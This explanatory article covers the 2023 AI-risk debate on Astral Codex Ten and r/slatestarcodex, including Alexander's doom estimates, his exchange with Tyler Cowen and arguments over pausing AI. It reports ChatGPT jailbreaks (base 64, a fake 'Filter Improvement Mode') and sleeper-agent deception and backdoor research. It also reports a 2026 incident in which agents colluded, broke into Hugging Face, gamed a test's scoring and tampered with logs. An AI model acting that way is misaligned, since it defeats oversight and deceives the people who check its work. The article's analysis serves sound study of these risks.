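# The AI debate on Astral Codex Ten and r/slatestarcodex after ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2023

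## Who was debating AI, and what did ChatGPT and GPT-4 change?

Astral Codex Ten is a blog by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area, and r/slatestarcodex is the Reddit forum that formed around its predecessor, Slate Star Codex. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and the end of 2023, readers of both argued about whether artificial intelligence was likely to kill everyone, how soon it might do so, and whether anyone should slow it down. Many of them had been having some version of this argument for years, mostly about machines that did not exist yet. After ChatGPT's release, they could also argue about a system that anyone could open in a browser and test for mistakes.

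AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI about as capable as a human across most mental tasks, though people used the term much more loosely after GPT-4 arrived. Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its makers, or humanity, want. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level. In 2022, for instance, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected human-like AI around 2040. P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Some people include a permanent loss of human control and others count only literal extinction, so two people who both answer 20% may be predicting different outcomes. In March 2023, Alexander put his own probability of what he called existential risk at 33%.

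### The blog, the subreddit and The Motte

Alexander started Slate Star Codex in February 2013. He took it down in June 2020 because, by his account, a New York Times reporter planned to print his full name. He returned in January 2021 with Astral Codex Ten, on the newsletter platform Substack, while the unofficial subreddit kept the old name. The blog usually covered subjects other than AI. Of the last twenty or so posts of 2021 listed in Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap*, three are about land-value tax, one is about ancient plagues, and none has AI in its title. The audience was large for a blog of this kind, with 7,341 people filling in the 2022 reader survey. It included people in the AI industry, such as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has praised Alexander's writing.

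Much of the discussion took place in open threads, weekly posts where readers could comment on any topic. One from late March 2023 included remarks on the letter calling for a pause in AI training, a long argument about pensions, and a question about what people do in their heads during an exam. The subreddit had a similar monthly thread, and people moved between the two. That spring, one reader got no replies to a question on Reddit and realized the account was shadow-banned, which meant its posts were hidden without notice. The reader then reposted the question on the blog.

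The Motte is a separate forum descended from the subreddit. Its core is a weekly thread for political argument, which moved from r/slatestarcodex to its own subreddit in 2019 and left Reddit in 2022. The introduction to the thread for the week of GPT-4's release, *Culture War Roundup for the week of March 13, 2023* (2023), warns that such arguments "generate a lot of heat and little light".

LessWrong, the forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, influenced all of these places. Alexander also wrote there, and his blog shares many of its readers. Yudkowsky had long argued on the forum that a sufficiently capable AI would probably destroy humanity, so regulars knew the argument and the standard replies well before 2022. In 2014 Alexander was already mocking newspaper coverage of AI risk. In February 2022 the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), which publishes audio versions of his posts,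 carried his summary of Yudkowsky's dispute with the researcher Ajeya Cotra over "biological anchors", a way of forecasting AI from estimates of how much computing a brain does.

### From ChatGPT to the autumn debate on a pause

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 12 December 2022 | Alexander publishes his post on AI companies' lack of control over their AIs |
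| February 2023 | Microsoft launches a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, which soon threatens some of its users |
| 24 February 2023 | OpenAI publishes "Planning for AGI and Beyond", a statement of how it means to handle human-level AI |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training AIs more powerful than GPT-4 |
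| 29 March 2023 | Time publishes an article by Yudkowsky calling for a shutdown of advanced AI development |
| September–October 2023 | Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum debate a pause, and Alexander reviews their arguments |

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), his response to the company's statement, Alexander guessed that Bing's chatbot was a rough draft of GPT-4 that OpenAI had given Microsoft, and that Microsoft had skipped much of the training that makes a model polite. He called this "total guesswork". Two weeks later Lizka, a poster on the Effective Altruism Forum, passed on confirmation that Bing ran on GPT-4. This supported the first part of his guess, but not the part about Microsoft skipping training. It also meant that the public had been talking to GPT-4 for about five weeks before the model had an official name. One person complained in reply that OpenAI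 was in effect running a behavioural experiment on more than 100 million people without the oversight normally required for experiments on human subjects.

OpenAI described GPT-4 as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios" but at human level on various professional and academic tests, in an announcement that Willison (2023) quoted on his software blog the same day. Alexander's readers could also judge progress by chess. A few years earlier, he had written about attempts to get GPT-2, a 2019 predecessor, to play the game, but it could not reliably make legal moves. In March 2023 he linked to a report of Bing making only legal moves and playing at about the level of a reasonable beginner, though other people who tried it got worse results.

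The biggest change seems to have been that more people outside the community were listening. Alexander wrote in April that people who worked on alignment had always expected politicians to ignore them until some "fire alarm" went off, which they imagined as something like an AI destroying a city. He was surprised that the alarm was just that "GPT-4 got released and was very good".

AI was the main subject of only a small share of Alexander's posts around the time of ChatGPT's release. By a rough count of the blog's archive, he published about sixty posts between early November 2022 and early February 2023, at least a third of them open threads, surveys and housekeeping. Five were mainly about AI, including one published just before ChatGPT came out. For the months after that, two machine-made indexes, both titled *GPT-4*, list posts that mention GPT-4. Combined and with duplicates removed,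 they include two posts from 2022 and about twenty from 2023. Six of the 2023 posts appeared before the end of March and only two or three after September.

These figures need some discounting, because a mention can be a passing joke in a short story, and few people had reason to name GPT-4 before it existed. Still, the timing suggests that the surge on the blog is tied more to the spring of 2023 than to ChatGPT itself. The indexes don't include comment totals, so they measure what Alexander wrote but not how much his readers argued back. No count of the subreddit's AI threads in these months has come to light, nor has any notice from its moderators about too many of them. The impression that AI took over r/slatestarcodex in 2023 may well be right, but it is unconfirmed.

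### Why a misbehaving chatbot mattered

In December 2022, less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Alexander published *Perhaps It Is A Bad Thing*, a post about the leading AI companies' failure to control what they had built. Journalists and bored users were making a game of getting the chatbot to say something vile.

OpenAI had tried hard to prevent this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The company starts with a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. People ask it questions, including awkward ones, and rate the answers. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the kinds of answer people liked more probable and the kinds they disliked less so. (In practice, a second model learns to imitate the raters and does most of the rating.) The effect generalizes, so giving racist answers low ratings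 makes sexist ones rarer too, and nobody has to write a rule for either.

It spreads only so far, though. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had used human ratings in a similar way to stop a story-writing AI from describing violence, and had needed about six thousand bad examples to halve the failure rate. Alexander guessed that each further six thousand might halve it again, but that it would never reach zero. On that guess, sixty thousand examples would cut failures about a thousandfold and still leave some for a determined user to find.

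Determined users got ChatGPT to explain how to hotwire a car by asking in base 64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. They got a drug recipe by telling the chatbot that it was in a nonexistent "Filter Improvement Mode". Alexander thought these failures were more telling than the offensive remarks, because a chatbot might pick up racism from the human writing it learned from, but a person who refused a request in English wouldn't then grant it in base 64.

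Even if the worst result was a recipe that a search engine could have found, Alexander thought the failures mattered because they refuted some old reassurances about AI. One was that an AI does only what its programmers tell it to do, but OpenAI had not told ChatGPT to explain car theft. Another was that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to know what its makers had meant. But users could ask ChatGPT to play Yudkowsky, and it would explain clearly why a given answer was wrong and then supply the answer. Alexander did not treat this as settled. He had heard rumours that stronger models did a little better, and he admitted that he, too, eats bagels when he can explain that he shouldn't.

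He also thought the ratings could teach the wrong thing even when they worked. Raters want answers that are helpful, true and inoffensive, and sometimes no answer is all three. ChatGPT made up confident replies to questions it could not answer, and when somebody asked whether men are taller than women on average, it avoided the question. Marking down evasive answers may lead to more offensive ones, and marking those down may lead to more false ones, so training can keep replacing one fault with another.

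The post's most serious worry, and the one with the least evidence, was that a model that understood its own situation could behave well while people were rating it and do as it liked afterwards. Alexander said ChatGPT was not nearly intelligent enough for this, so nothing users had found in December 2022 was evidence for or against it. He claimed that RLHF as OpenAI practised it offered no defence against such a model, and that people at the companies freely admitted they had nothing better.

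Alexander still expected OpenAI to solve its public-relations problem. He wrote that the company had probably released ChatGPT partly so the public would find its faults for free. After enough patching, he thought, it might become as secure as ordinary computer systems, which only spy agencies and a few obsessives can break into. The GPT-4 announcement fits this rather well, since OpenAI credited six months of alignment work that drew on adversarial testing and lessons from ChatGPT. But patching requires failures to learn from. That suits a chatbot, but Alexander thought the method would fail with the first system for which a single failure would be a disaster. He hoped the early failures would be small. In the meantime, he thought people who wanted less racist chatbots and people who feared extinction should stop quarrelling over whose concern mattered, because both were complaining that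 companies could not control what they sold.

### Does GPT-4 think?

For many readers, how much this mattered depended on what sort of thing GPT-4 was, which people had been arguing about since before its release. In his June 2022 post *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander argued against Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who held that making language models bigger would not get them to human-level reasoning. Marcus offered to bet that within a day of getting GPT-4, he and a colleague would find plenty of failures in its physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he didn't expect GPT-4 to be perfect either. He gave close to even odds that human intelligence is mostly a scaled-up version of chimpanzee intelligence, and objected only to Marcus's certainty that scaling would not be enough.

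After GPT-4 came out, readers repeated the same arguments in the comments, with less patience. Somebody protested the ban of a commenter whose opponent had just compared him to a parrot. One sceptic, who admitted to not having tested GPT-4, granted that it might be better at what GPT-3 did but denied that this brought it any closer to AGI, because OpenAI had only built something that produced more plausible-sounding text.

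Another sceptic, who sided with Marcus and the linguist Noam Chomsky, questioned a new paper in which Microsoft researchers credited GPT-4 with "sparks" of AGI. This reader asked what they meant by AGI and how anyone could check the claim when OpenAI would not disclose the training data. The sceptic was also unimpressed by a famous incident from GPT-4's safety testing, in which the model got a gig worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep bots out) by pretending to be a blind person. The sceptic argued that a model trained on the internet will reproduce the internet's deceptions. The sceptic added that a small child reasons better with far less data, and that "we can forget about AGI" until science understands how the human mind does this.

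The comparison with a child drew the best replies. One commenter pointed out that evolution has already fitted a baby's brain for vision, movement and language. Another said his baby daughter took in far more data than GPT-4 ever had, through her eyes, ears and skin, and was remarkably slow to teach. These replies are slightly at odds, but either is enough to show that the comparison is unfair. That doesn't mean GPT-4 reasons well. The demand to understand the mind first is even weaker, since engineers had already built systems that beat people at particular tasks without that understanding.

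Chomsky published an article that treated a chatbot's refusal to take a moral position on terraforming Mars as a sign that it lacked intelligence. But the refusal was a product decision, not a limit of the technology. When a commenter put the same question to a version without the politeness training, it readily gave a moral opinion.

The baby's father made the fullest case on the other side. He agreed that GPT-4 was not an AGI but found it alarming anyway. GPT-3 had no senses and, by his reckoning, about a thousandth as many connections as a human brain has synapses, yet it could often pass for a person in conversation. It also wrote everything in a single pass, unable to go back and correct a word, whereas people plan, draft and revise. He suggested that a system that could do the same might need no more command of language than GPT-2 had, in which case an ordinary PC could run an AGI.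 That last step is a guess based on a loose analogy, since nobody has shown that a connection in a model is equivalent to a synapse, but his point about revision was good. Another reader observed that simply telling the models to work step by step and check their answers already improved their reasoning a lot. A third listed what was still missing, such as persistence and a way for a model to direct its own attention, and expected future models to have all of it.

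Alexander used the word AGI loosely. At the start of March 2023 he defined it as "human-level AI". By the end of the month, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he wrote that GPT-4 "sort of qualifies as an AGI". Later that year, in a discussion of how fast AI might take off, he estimated that training a model like GPT-4 took about 10^24 operations and cited a median estimate of 10^35 for a human-level model, a hundred billion times more. These uses are hard to fit under one definition. Probably he meant "general" when he described GPT-4 and "as good as a person" when he compared training requirements, and a fair amount of the heated argument in the comments came from the same ambiguity.

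In the Marcus post, Alexander had also given a reason for not caring very much which side was right. Douglas Hofstadter, who writes about minds and machines, predicted in 1979 that any program able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to get bored of chess and prefer poetry. Instead, Deep Blue beat the world champion but could not play checkers. Sceptics can take this as proof that a system can perform impressively without a general mind. Alexander drew the less comfortable conclusion that a system can achieve a great deal without one. He imagined alien archaeologists studying an AI that had conquered the Earth, and concluding that it had only matched patterns from the lives of Caesar and Alexander the Great and had never shown true intelligence.

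If that is right, what matters is whether greater intelligence lets one kind of creature overpower another, which the commenters also debated. One asserted that in nature it always does. Another replied that humans are the only example, and that chimpanzees, though much cleverer than mice, could not wipe out the local mice if they tried. This reader thought that human intelligence differs in kind from animal intelligence, and that a machine would need a third kind, for which nobody has any evidence, to dominate people as people dominate chimps. Asked whether there was evidence that this was impossible, the reader said no, but added that there was also no evidence against a fleet of alien warships coming to demolish the Earth. Someone else in the thread had already named this style of argument "null hypothesis football", in which each side treats its own position as the default and waits for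 the other to offer proof.

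## Why did Scott Alexander put the risk of extinction at about one in three?

On 13 March 2023, the day before GPT-4 came out, Alexander published *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*. "Doomer" is slang for someone who thinks AI will probably kill or disempower humanity. Alexander wrote that most online arguments were between people who put the risk at zero and people who put it higher. He focused on disagreements within the second group and listed their estimates.

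| Who | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 2% |
| Will MacAskill, philosopher | 3% |
| Median machine-learning researcher in a survey by Katja Grace | 5–10% |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 10–20% |
| Average person working on alignment | about 30% |
| Alexander himself | about 33% |
| Eli Lifland, forecaster | 35% |
| Holden Karnofsky, a funder of AI safety work | 50%, on a related question |
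| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 90% |

In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, a reader pointed out that Karnofsky's question was very different from Alexander's. Karnofsky had estimated the chance that humans would stop being the main force in world events if AI able to automate research arrived this century. Another reader added that people might lose that position and still live very well. Alexander's 33% was the chance of extinction. He called it "very plausible that we die", though he leaned towards humanity surviving, at least in the short run.

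Alexander didn't calculate the 33%, and he admitted that he went back and forth more than he could justify. A hostile commenter on Astral Codex Ten later accused him of picking a number low enough to look sane to outsiders and high enough to keep his standing among believers. A defender replied that the case for the number was spread across many earlier posts and "the inside of Scott's head". In the March essay, Alexander explained why he thought humanity was more likely than not to survive, and why he couldn't be very sure.

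### Which AI comes first?

Alexander began by granting most of the pessimists' argument. He assumed that an AI could have a single overriding goal, and that nobody could specify human values well enough to make that goal safe. He also assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine could escape any confinement and invent a weapon that kills everyone at once. He called this machine the world-killer. The AIs of early 2023, by contrast, were bundles of habits without consistent goals. They usually gave decent answers to questions, and they couldn't invent superweapons.

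In between, he expected many generations of intermediate AI, stronger than the systems of 2023 but too weak to kill everyone on their own. People could get useful work out of these AIs in any of three cases. The AIs might answer questions without having goals of their own. Their goals might match human ones in the situations their training covered, and people could use them only in those situations. Or they might have bad goals but be so much weaker than humanity that people could coerce or bargain with them.

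A world-killer would have to invent its weapons alone, while people were trying to stop it. Einstein and John von Neumann weren't clever enough to do that, so Alexander inferred that AIs as clever as they were would arrive before world-killers. He imagined, for example, genius-level AI in the 2030s and world-killers in the 2040s. Millions of copies of the earlier AIs could then do the equivalent of centuries of work on alignment. Failing that, researchers might learn from each generation's faults how to handle the next, or the faults might frighten everyone into slowing down. Friendly AIs could also help prevent particular dangers. If one warned in 2050 that a certain virus could become a superpathogen, millions of others could work on vaccines before any malevolent AI could use it.

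The question, then, was whether AIs able to prevent the destruction of the world, with all the computing power, data and human help they wanted, would come before an AI able to destroy it in secret and under hostile conditions. Alexander thought they would. The argument is attractive because nobody has to solve alignment before getting AI help with it, but it assumes that the AIs are really helping.

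### The cake and the sugar crystals

New technology has bugs, and engineers find them when, for example, a rocket explodes on the launchpad. Alexander talked to pessimists and reconstructed their argument that a bug in what an AI wants is different, because a clever AI has a reason to hide it. He imagined an AI that people train to make cake but that, because of how training works, actually wants a certain arrangement of sugar and fat molecules. Cake satisfies this want 94%, and a bizarre crystal of no interest to humans satisfies it 99.9%. The AI knows that people would turn it off or retrain it if it started making crystals, so it makes cake and waits.

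Alexander compared an AI that hides its goals to an American secretly devoted to the Soviet Union. A smart one acts like a patriot, spends years getting into the CIA and waits for something worth passing on, rather than shouting slogans in the town square or attacking a military base with a homemade bomb. Few people can do this, because most lie badly, can't bear to betray their friends for years, and mainly want to eat and raise families. An AI might have none of these weaknesses.

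If some intermediate AIs are sleeper agents of this kind, Alexander's hopes could all fail. People who ask them to solve alignment will get a convincing, easy-to-use answer that is wrong. Researchers who study failures will find only those of AIs too stupid to hide them. No frightening accident will alarm the public, because a sleeper agent gains nothing by failing in an obvious way. Using such AIs for defence would be like fighting the USSR with a unit made up of Soviet spies. If superweapons are impossible, the sleeper agents can wait while people hand them industry, the economy and the military.

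One commenter on Astral Codex Ten doubted the last part, arguing that we don't make the cleverest people dictators and that no airline has dared to do without pilots. The commenter also thought an AI would struggle to fool us, since people are far cleverer than dogs and still find dogs hard to fool. That comparison is weaker because, as a reader of the March essay had noted, language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and nobody has anything similar from dogs.

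Alexander had no real example of a sleeper agent, but Hubinger and colleagues later created some. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), they trained language models to behave well until a particular trigger appeared, and then to pursue harmful ends. The hidden behaviour survived further training on good examples, RLHF, and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to expose bad behaviour. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, and so to hide the behaviour more effectively. This counts heavily against the hope that standard methods would remove such deception, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces it, because the researchers trained it in deliberately.

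The survey also quotes Apollo Research's finding that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes doubled down on a deception when asked follow-up questions. This behavior is closer to Alexander's worry, though a competent sleeper agent would avoid prompting such questions.

### Six questions that separate the two cases

Alexander listed six questions on which the optimistic and pessimistic cases differ. The first is coherence, or how consistently an AI pursues a single goal. Pessimists argue that training a machine hard enough to achieve something gives it a goal of its own. They also argue that minds become more coherent as they become smarter. Ants run on reflexes, while humans pursue goals in ways evolution never trained them to, such as joining dating sites. But GPT was much more capable than Alexander would have expected of something with so little coherence. He expected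 humanity to die if AIs become single-minded at around IQ 150, and to muddle through if that happens at around IQ 1,000. He was optimistic because he guessed that the change would be gradual.

Even a single-minded AI might need allies. The cake-maker could propose to a steak-making robot, which secretly wants protein crystals, that they overthrow humanity and divide the Earth. Or it could offer to show its makers what had gone wrong with it in exchange for a million dollars to spend on sugar crystals. Alexander thought humans might be the better partners, because two AIs obsessed with different things have little reason to unite. A revolt would also take a lot of discussion, which people could notice. Yudkowsky worried that superintelligences might not need to discuss anything, because better theories of decision-making would let them make binding commitments without communicating. Humans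 couldn't do this, so they couldn't join the alliance. Alexander agreed that this ability would be a very bad sign, but even human geniuses don't seem to have it, so he expected AIs to become good at alignment research before they gained it. He found it harder to dismiss the point that anyone who can afford to train an AI can afford to run hundreds of millions of copies, all talking to each other at inhuman speed.

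In July 2026 something like this happened on a small scale. OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be working on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, according to their report, reposted by beSpacific (2026). One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), summarised the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, or closed-off computing environments, had used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on the whole test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it, and tried to tamper with logs.

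This counts against the hope that misbehaving AIs would find it hard to cooperate. Alexander was right that they would have to talk at length and leave something for people to read, but that did not prevent the break-in. However, the agents were trying to do well on a test that people had given them, not carrying out a patient secret plan to fill the Earth with crystals. The LessWrong copy of the report also includes one agent that judged another's uploads to be malicious and refused to take part.

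Next, Alexander asked how much harder it is to solve alignment than to check someone else's solution. It took Newton to invent calculus, but plenty of high-school students can use it and confirm that it works. People could check an AI's solution if it were like calculus, but if it were a string of incomprehensible characters to feed to the next AI, they would have to trust the AI that wrote it. A pessimistic friend replied that students can also use Newton's theory of gravity, but it took Einstein to notice that it was slightly wrong. Alexander hoped that some approaches would be easier to check than others. Researchers could test a tool for reading an AI's thoughts, for instance, on many different AIs.

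A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that a misaligned AI will lie about how to build an aligned one, and that people who can detect misalignment don't need its help. The second claim seems wrong, because recognising a good solution is often much easier than finding one, which was the point of the calculus example.

### Nanotechnology and sudden jumps

The fourth question was how easy superweapons are to make. Alexander thought nuclear weapons and pandemics would be poor choices for a world-killing AI, because without people the power plants would stop and the AI would shut down. It would have to wait until robots ran nearly all of industry, or invent nanotechnology, molecule-sized machines that copy themselves, which he described as "an industrial base in a can". Yudkowsky thought an AI about as clever as von Neumann might learn enough to secretly train a second AI to design them. If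 he was right, there would be very little time between helpful AIs and deadly ones. Some scientists think such machines are impossible, in which case the result would probably be more like a slave revolt than the end of the world.

The best technical argument in the comments on Astral Codex Ten was that bacteria have had a billion years to evolve defences against everything that attacks them, so a nanobot is unlikely to do anything nature hasn't tried. Somebody answered that large animals also had millions of years to evolve defences, but humans were still able to shoot them. Someone replied that humans had fire and forges, while a self-copying nanobot has to carry its own tools and build itself from the same common elements as bacteria, using the same chemical energy. Another reader suggested that it could steal energy from living cells, as viruses do, but then wondered why viruses had never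 done anything comparable.

Another commenter separated two questions that the others had treated as one. The first was whether tiny machines could kill all humans, which seemed likely given what pandemics and crop diseases can do. The second was whether they could also support a world of working AIs after the humans were gone, which was much less clear. Neither requires wiping out every microbe, which answers part of the bacterial objection. But even a brilliant designer might still need a lot of trial and error in the real world, as critics had argued, and an AI that has to run thousands of experiments is easier to catch than one that gets everything right by thinking.

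Other readers thought Alexander had been too quick to rule out a pandemic, because an AI might be clever enough to design a virus but not strategic enough to realise that it needed people to survive. One reply is that an AI able to hide its work from humans would have to understand how much it needed them, though this wouldn't stop an AI that didn't mind dying. Some humans might also want to use AI to kill everyone. One reader answered that the first to control a superintelligence would probably be a company or government with no wish to destroy the world, and that this would allow time to prepare defences as long as nobody gave the model away.

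The fifth question was the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, worried that general intelligence might be a specific thing that a training run could stumble on. Perhaps 999 runs produce a dumb collection of habits and the thousandth produces an agent with goals, which goes from IQ 90 to IQ 1,000 with little or nothing in between. Alexander took comfort from the gradual progress of recent years. A commenter doubted that anything so special separates humans from apes, apart from language, which AI already had. Alexander apologised for leaving takeoff until fifth, since some people think everything depends on it. His whole argument for optimism does depend on it, because it requires a period of intermediate AI.

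Finally, Alexander asked what would happen if people caught a few sleeper agents. They might conclude that any AI could be one, or they might decide that one cake-making robot had gone insane and the rest were fine. The second response would be like a car company refusing a recall, except that the AIs would be helping with the cover-up. He wasn't very hopeful, but people's alarm over Bing had encouraged him a little, and the coronavirus had taught him that the public can switch quickly from underreacting to overreacting.

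The response to the incidents of 2026 fits neither picture very well. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic had reported similar escapes, and METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major companies. METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the "motives" behind the worst, ideally with outsiders conducting or reviewing the investigations. That goes further than ignoring the incidents, but falls far short of withdrawing the models. A reader of the LessWrong copy complained that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms on the investigators and then taken credit for their independence. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR also rates incidents by how far an agent overstepped its limits and how much it tried to conceal. These ratings are useful for agents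 that get caught, but the data would never include a sleeper agent that avoided detection.

### Tyler Cowen and the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy"

Later in March, the economist Tyler Cowen questioned whether anyone could usefully predict such things. *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, argued that most Americans had lived in a bubble of American dominance and slow technological change, which AI was about to burst. Cowen pointed out that nobody at the start of printing knew it would bring both the scientific revolution and the writings of Hitler, and he thought anyone replaying history would still want the printing press. He recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI, which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. He also distrusted long arguments about doom because destruction is easier to describe than a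 complicated future that works, so people who keep arguing tend to become more pessimistic.

Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that since we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He said he had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's case, and tried three versions.

Maybe Cowen meant that things rarely kill all of humanity, so we should stick with that low base rate unless we have strong evidence against it. Alexander asked readers to imagine an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but it would be strange to conclude there was nothing to worry about. There is also no obvious base rate. Humans have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has killed everyone, which suggests a risk of about 0%. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent species has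 replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution and wiped it out every time, which suggests about 100%. Choosing between these rates requires an argument, which Cowen hadn't given.

Cowen may instead have meant that extinction is just one possibility out of a hundred. Alexander's reply was that the aliens could be scientists, missionaries or traders short of uranium, but thinking up more stories about them doesn't make the ship any safer. In the third version of the argument, a danger counts as zero until somebody proves it. Alexander compared this to doctors saying early in the pandemic that there was no evidence of the coronavirus spreading between humans, when nobody had studied whether it did.

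Alexander ended with a rule that a statement you are totally uncertain about should get a probability of 50%. This is the weakest part of his reply. A commenter objected that if you don't know what the words mean, you can't know whether they describe most things or hardly any. The rule also breaks down when there are several possible outcomes, since the aliens can't be 50% likely to trade, 50% likely to preach and 50% likely to kill everyone. Still, Alexander was right to ask what "a distant possibility" meant, since it could be 1% or 33%.

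Cowen called the reply "a gross misrepresentation" in *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He said Alexander had ignored his main point, that all this was happening anyway, and had also ignored China, historical reasoning, Friedrich Hayek and Knightian uncertainty. Hayek, an economist, stressed how little any planner can know about a whole society. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty that nobody can measure, unlike the risks that insurers price.

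Cowen's original post partly supports his complaint. He argued that the old stability was ending whatever anyone did, so people might as well get something in return, but he never said that everything would be fine. He also supported alignment work and had funded some of it. But he called extinction "a distant possibility, just like every other future", which is very close to Alexander's second version. Alexander answered him in the comments and linked the whole exchange in *Open Thread 270* so that readers could judge for themselves. Alexander respected people who thought the risk was serious but saw no way out of a race with China. He was annoyed that Cowen gave reasons why AI would be hard to stop and then acted as if he had shown that the risk was low.

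Alexander's three versions of Cowen's position don't include a better one. David Hume argued that people learn about cause and effect from experience. Nobody has any experience of superintelligence. A long chain of plausible steps can fail at any point, and history usually depends on things that nobody thought to include. On this view, people should refuse to give a number and keep following a policy that has worked, which is to let people invent things and deal with the results. A commenter on *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, a post by Richard Ngo of OpenAI, understood Cowen roughly this way.

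Asking an empiricist like this for a percentage misses the point. The starship example is harder for an empiricist to answer, because a good record with printing presses is no guide to dealing with aliens. Relying on past inventions assumes that AI is like them, which brings back the problem of choosing a base rate. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who agreed with Cowen about almost every other technology, made a similar argument in *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He expected that something smarter and faster than people, which anyone could copy and give goals, would end up in control whatever the details. He thought most of the resulting futures would be terrible, so uncertainty about the details didn't reassure him.

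Cowen wasn't consistently agnostic, either. One of Alexander's commenters noticed that Cowen thought nobody could predict what AI would do, but was confident that China would press ahead if America slowed down and that no international agreement was possible. Consistent empiricists would also have to change their minds as evidence came in. In March 2023 they could fairly say there was hardly any evidence. The experiments on deceptive models and the Hugging Face break-in are the sort of evidence they were asking for, even if neither involved a superintelligence.

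In April, Cowen asked on Marginal Revolution (2023) for a refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk was high. He had asked GPT-4 for one, and it couldn't find any. He granted that the claims might be right anyway. But in a later interview, quoted in a post about his challenge to develop an actual mathematical model, he still complained that "there isn't a single model done". Ngo agreed that alignment researchers had been remiss about writing formal papers, and knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case. But he didn't think a model would settle much. He meant his own paper to establish power-seeking AI as a credible scientific hypothesis, and he thought most people who found it credible would make investigating it a priority whether they put the risk at 10% or at 90%.

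## Should AI development be slowed, paused or stopped?

Cowen thought people should go ahead with AI and deal with the results. OpenAI planned to go ahead for now and be much more careful later. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Alexander compared this to ExxonMobil putting out an excellent statement on climate change. The imagined company has consulted the leading environmentalists and will do everything they ask "in the future, when climate change starts to be a real threat". An environmentalist might be touched but wonder what the company meant to do until then. Alexander thought OpenAI's statement was very good in the same ways, but OpenAI hadn't apologised for what it had done so far or offered to stop.

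The comparison isn't perfect, because every half-degree of warming does some damage, whereas GPT-3 hurt nobody. People who feared AI replied that harmless chatbots still "burn timeline", meaning they shorten the time left to make AI safe. Researchers might have twenty years to learn to control AI before superintelligence arrives, for example, but only eight once OpenAI makes a breakthrough and rivals rush to match it. Alexander took these figures from a shift in Metaculus forecasts, which he suspected was an overreaction.

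OpenAI's defence was that releasing models gradually gives researchers something concrete to study and everyone else time to adjust. Alexander pointed out that a company that really wanted this would wait until society had adapted to each model and researchers had learned all they could from it before releasing the next. Instead, ChatGPT, Bing's chatbot and GPT-4 all came out within four months.

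### Three arguments for hurrying

Alexander hadn't asked anyone at OpenAI why they were in such a hurry, but he guessed their reasoning from debates he had heard. In the race argument, the careful companies are two years ahead of the careless ones (usually Mark Zuckerberg or China), so they can pause for a total of two years before the others catch up. A pause now would give researchers two more years to study how to keep chatbots from saying bad words. They should learn far more from a pause just before dangerous AI arrives, when they could study systems that might invent superweapons. On this argument, the careful companies should go at full speed until then.

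The compute argument is a case for doing a lot of AI research now, so that later progress depends on adding computing power. People can probably cope with an AI of IQ 200, and might get it to help with alignment, but they might not cope with one of IQ 1,000, so they want a long gap between the two. If researchers have already found the best algorithms, the only way to get a much stronger AI is to buy much bigger computers. Going from $100 million of hardware to $1 billion takes a while, and people will notice. But if researchers have left easy improvements undiscovered, the IQ-200 AI could find them and jump to IQ 1,000 before anyone knows.

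The premise of the fire alarm argument is that nobody will take AI seriously until something frightening happens, such as an AI murdering a few people with a drone. It would be better for this to happen five years before superintelligence than five months before, and developing AI faster now might lengthen that interval.

Alexander doubted that anyone would get the time back. OpenAI's lead in language models had lasted a few months before Google, Facebook and Anthropic had something comparable, and small startups soon matched its image generator, DALL-E. The alignment researchers he talked to already had plenty of work to do on existing models. One of them said that hurrying had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing to experiment on. The plan also required companies to give up a commercial lead just when it became most valuable, and governments to react sensibly to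 a scare. His strongest argument is that leads vanish quickly, because this had already happened several times. His evidence about what researchers needed came from a handful of conversations.

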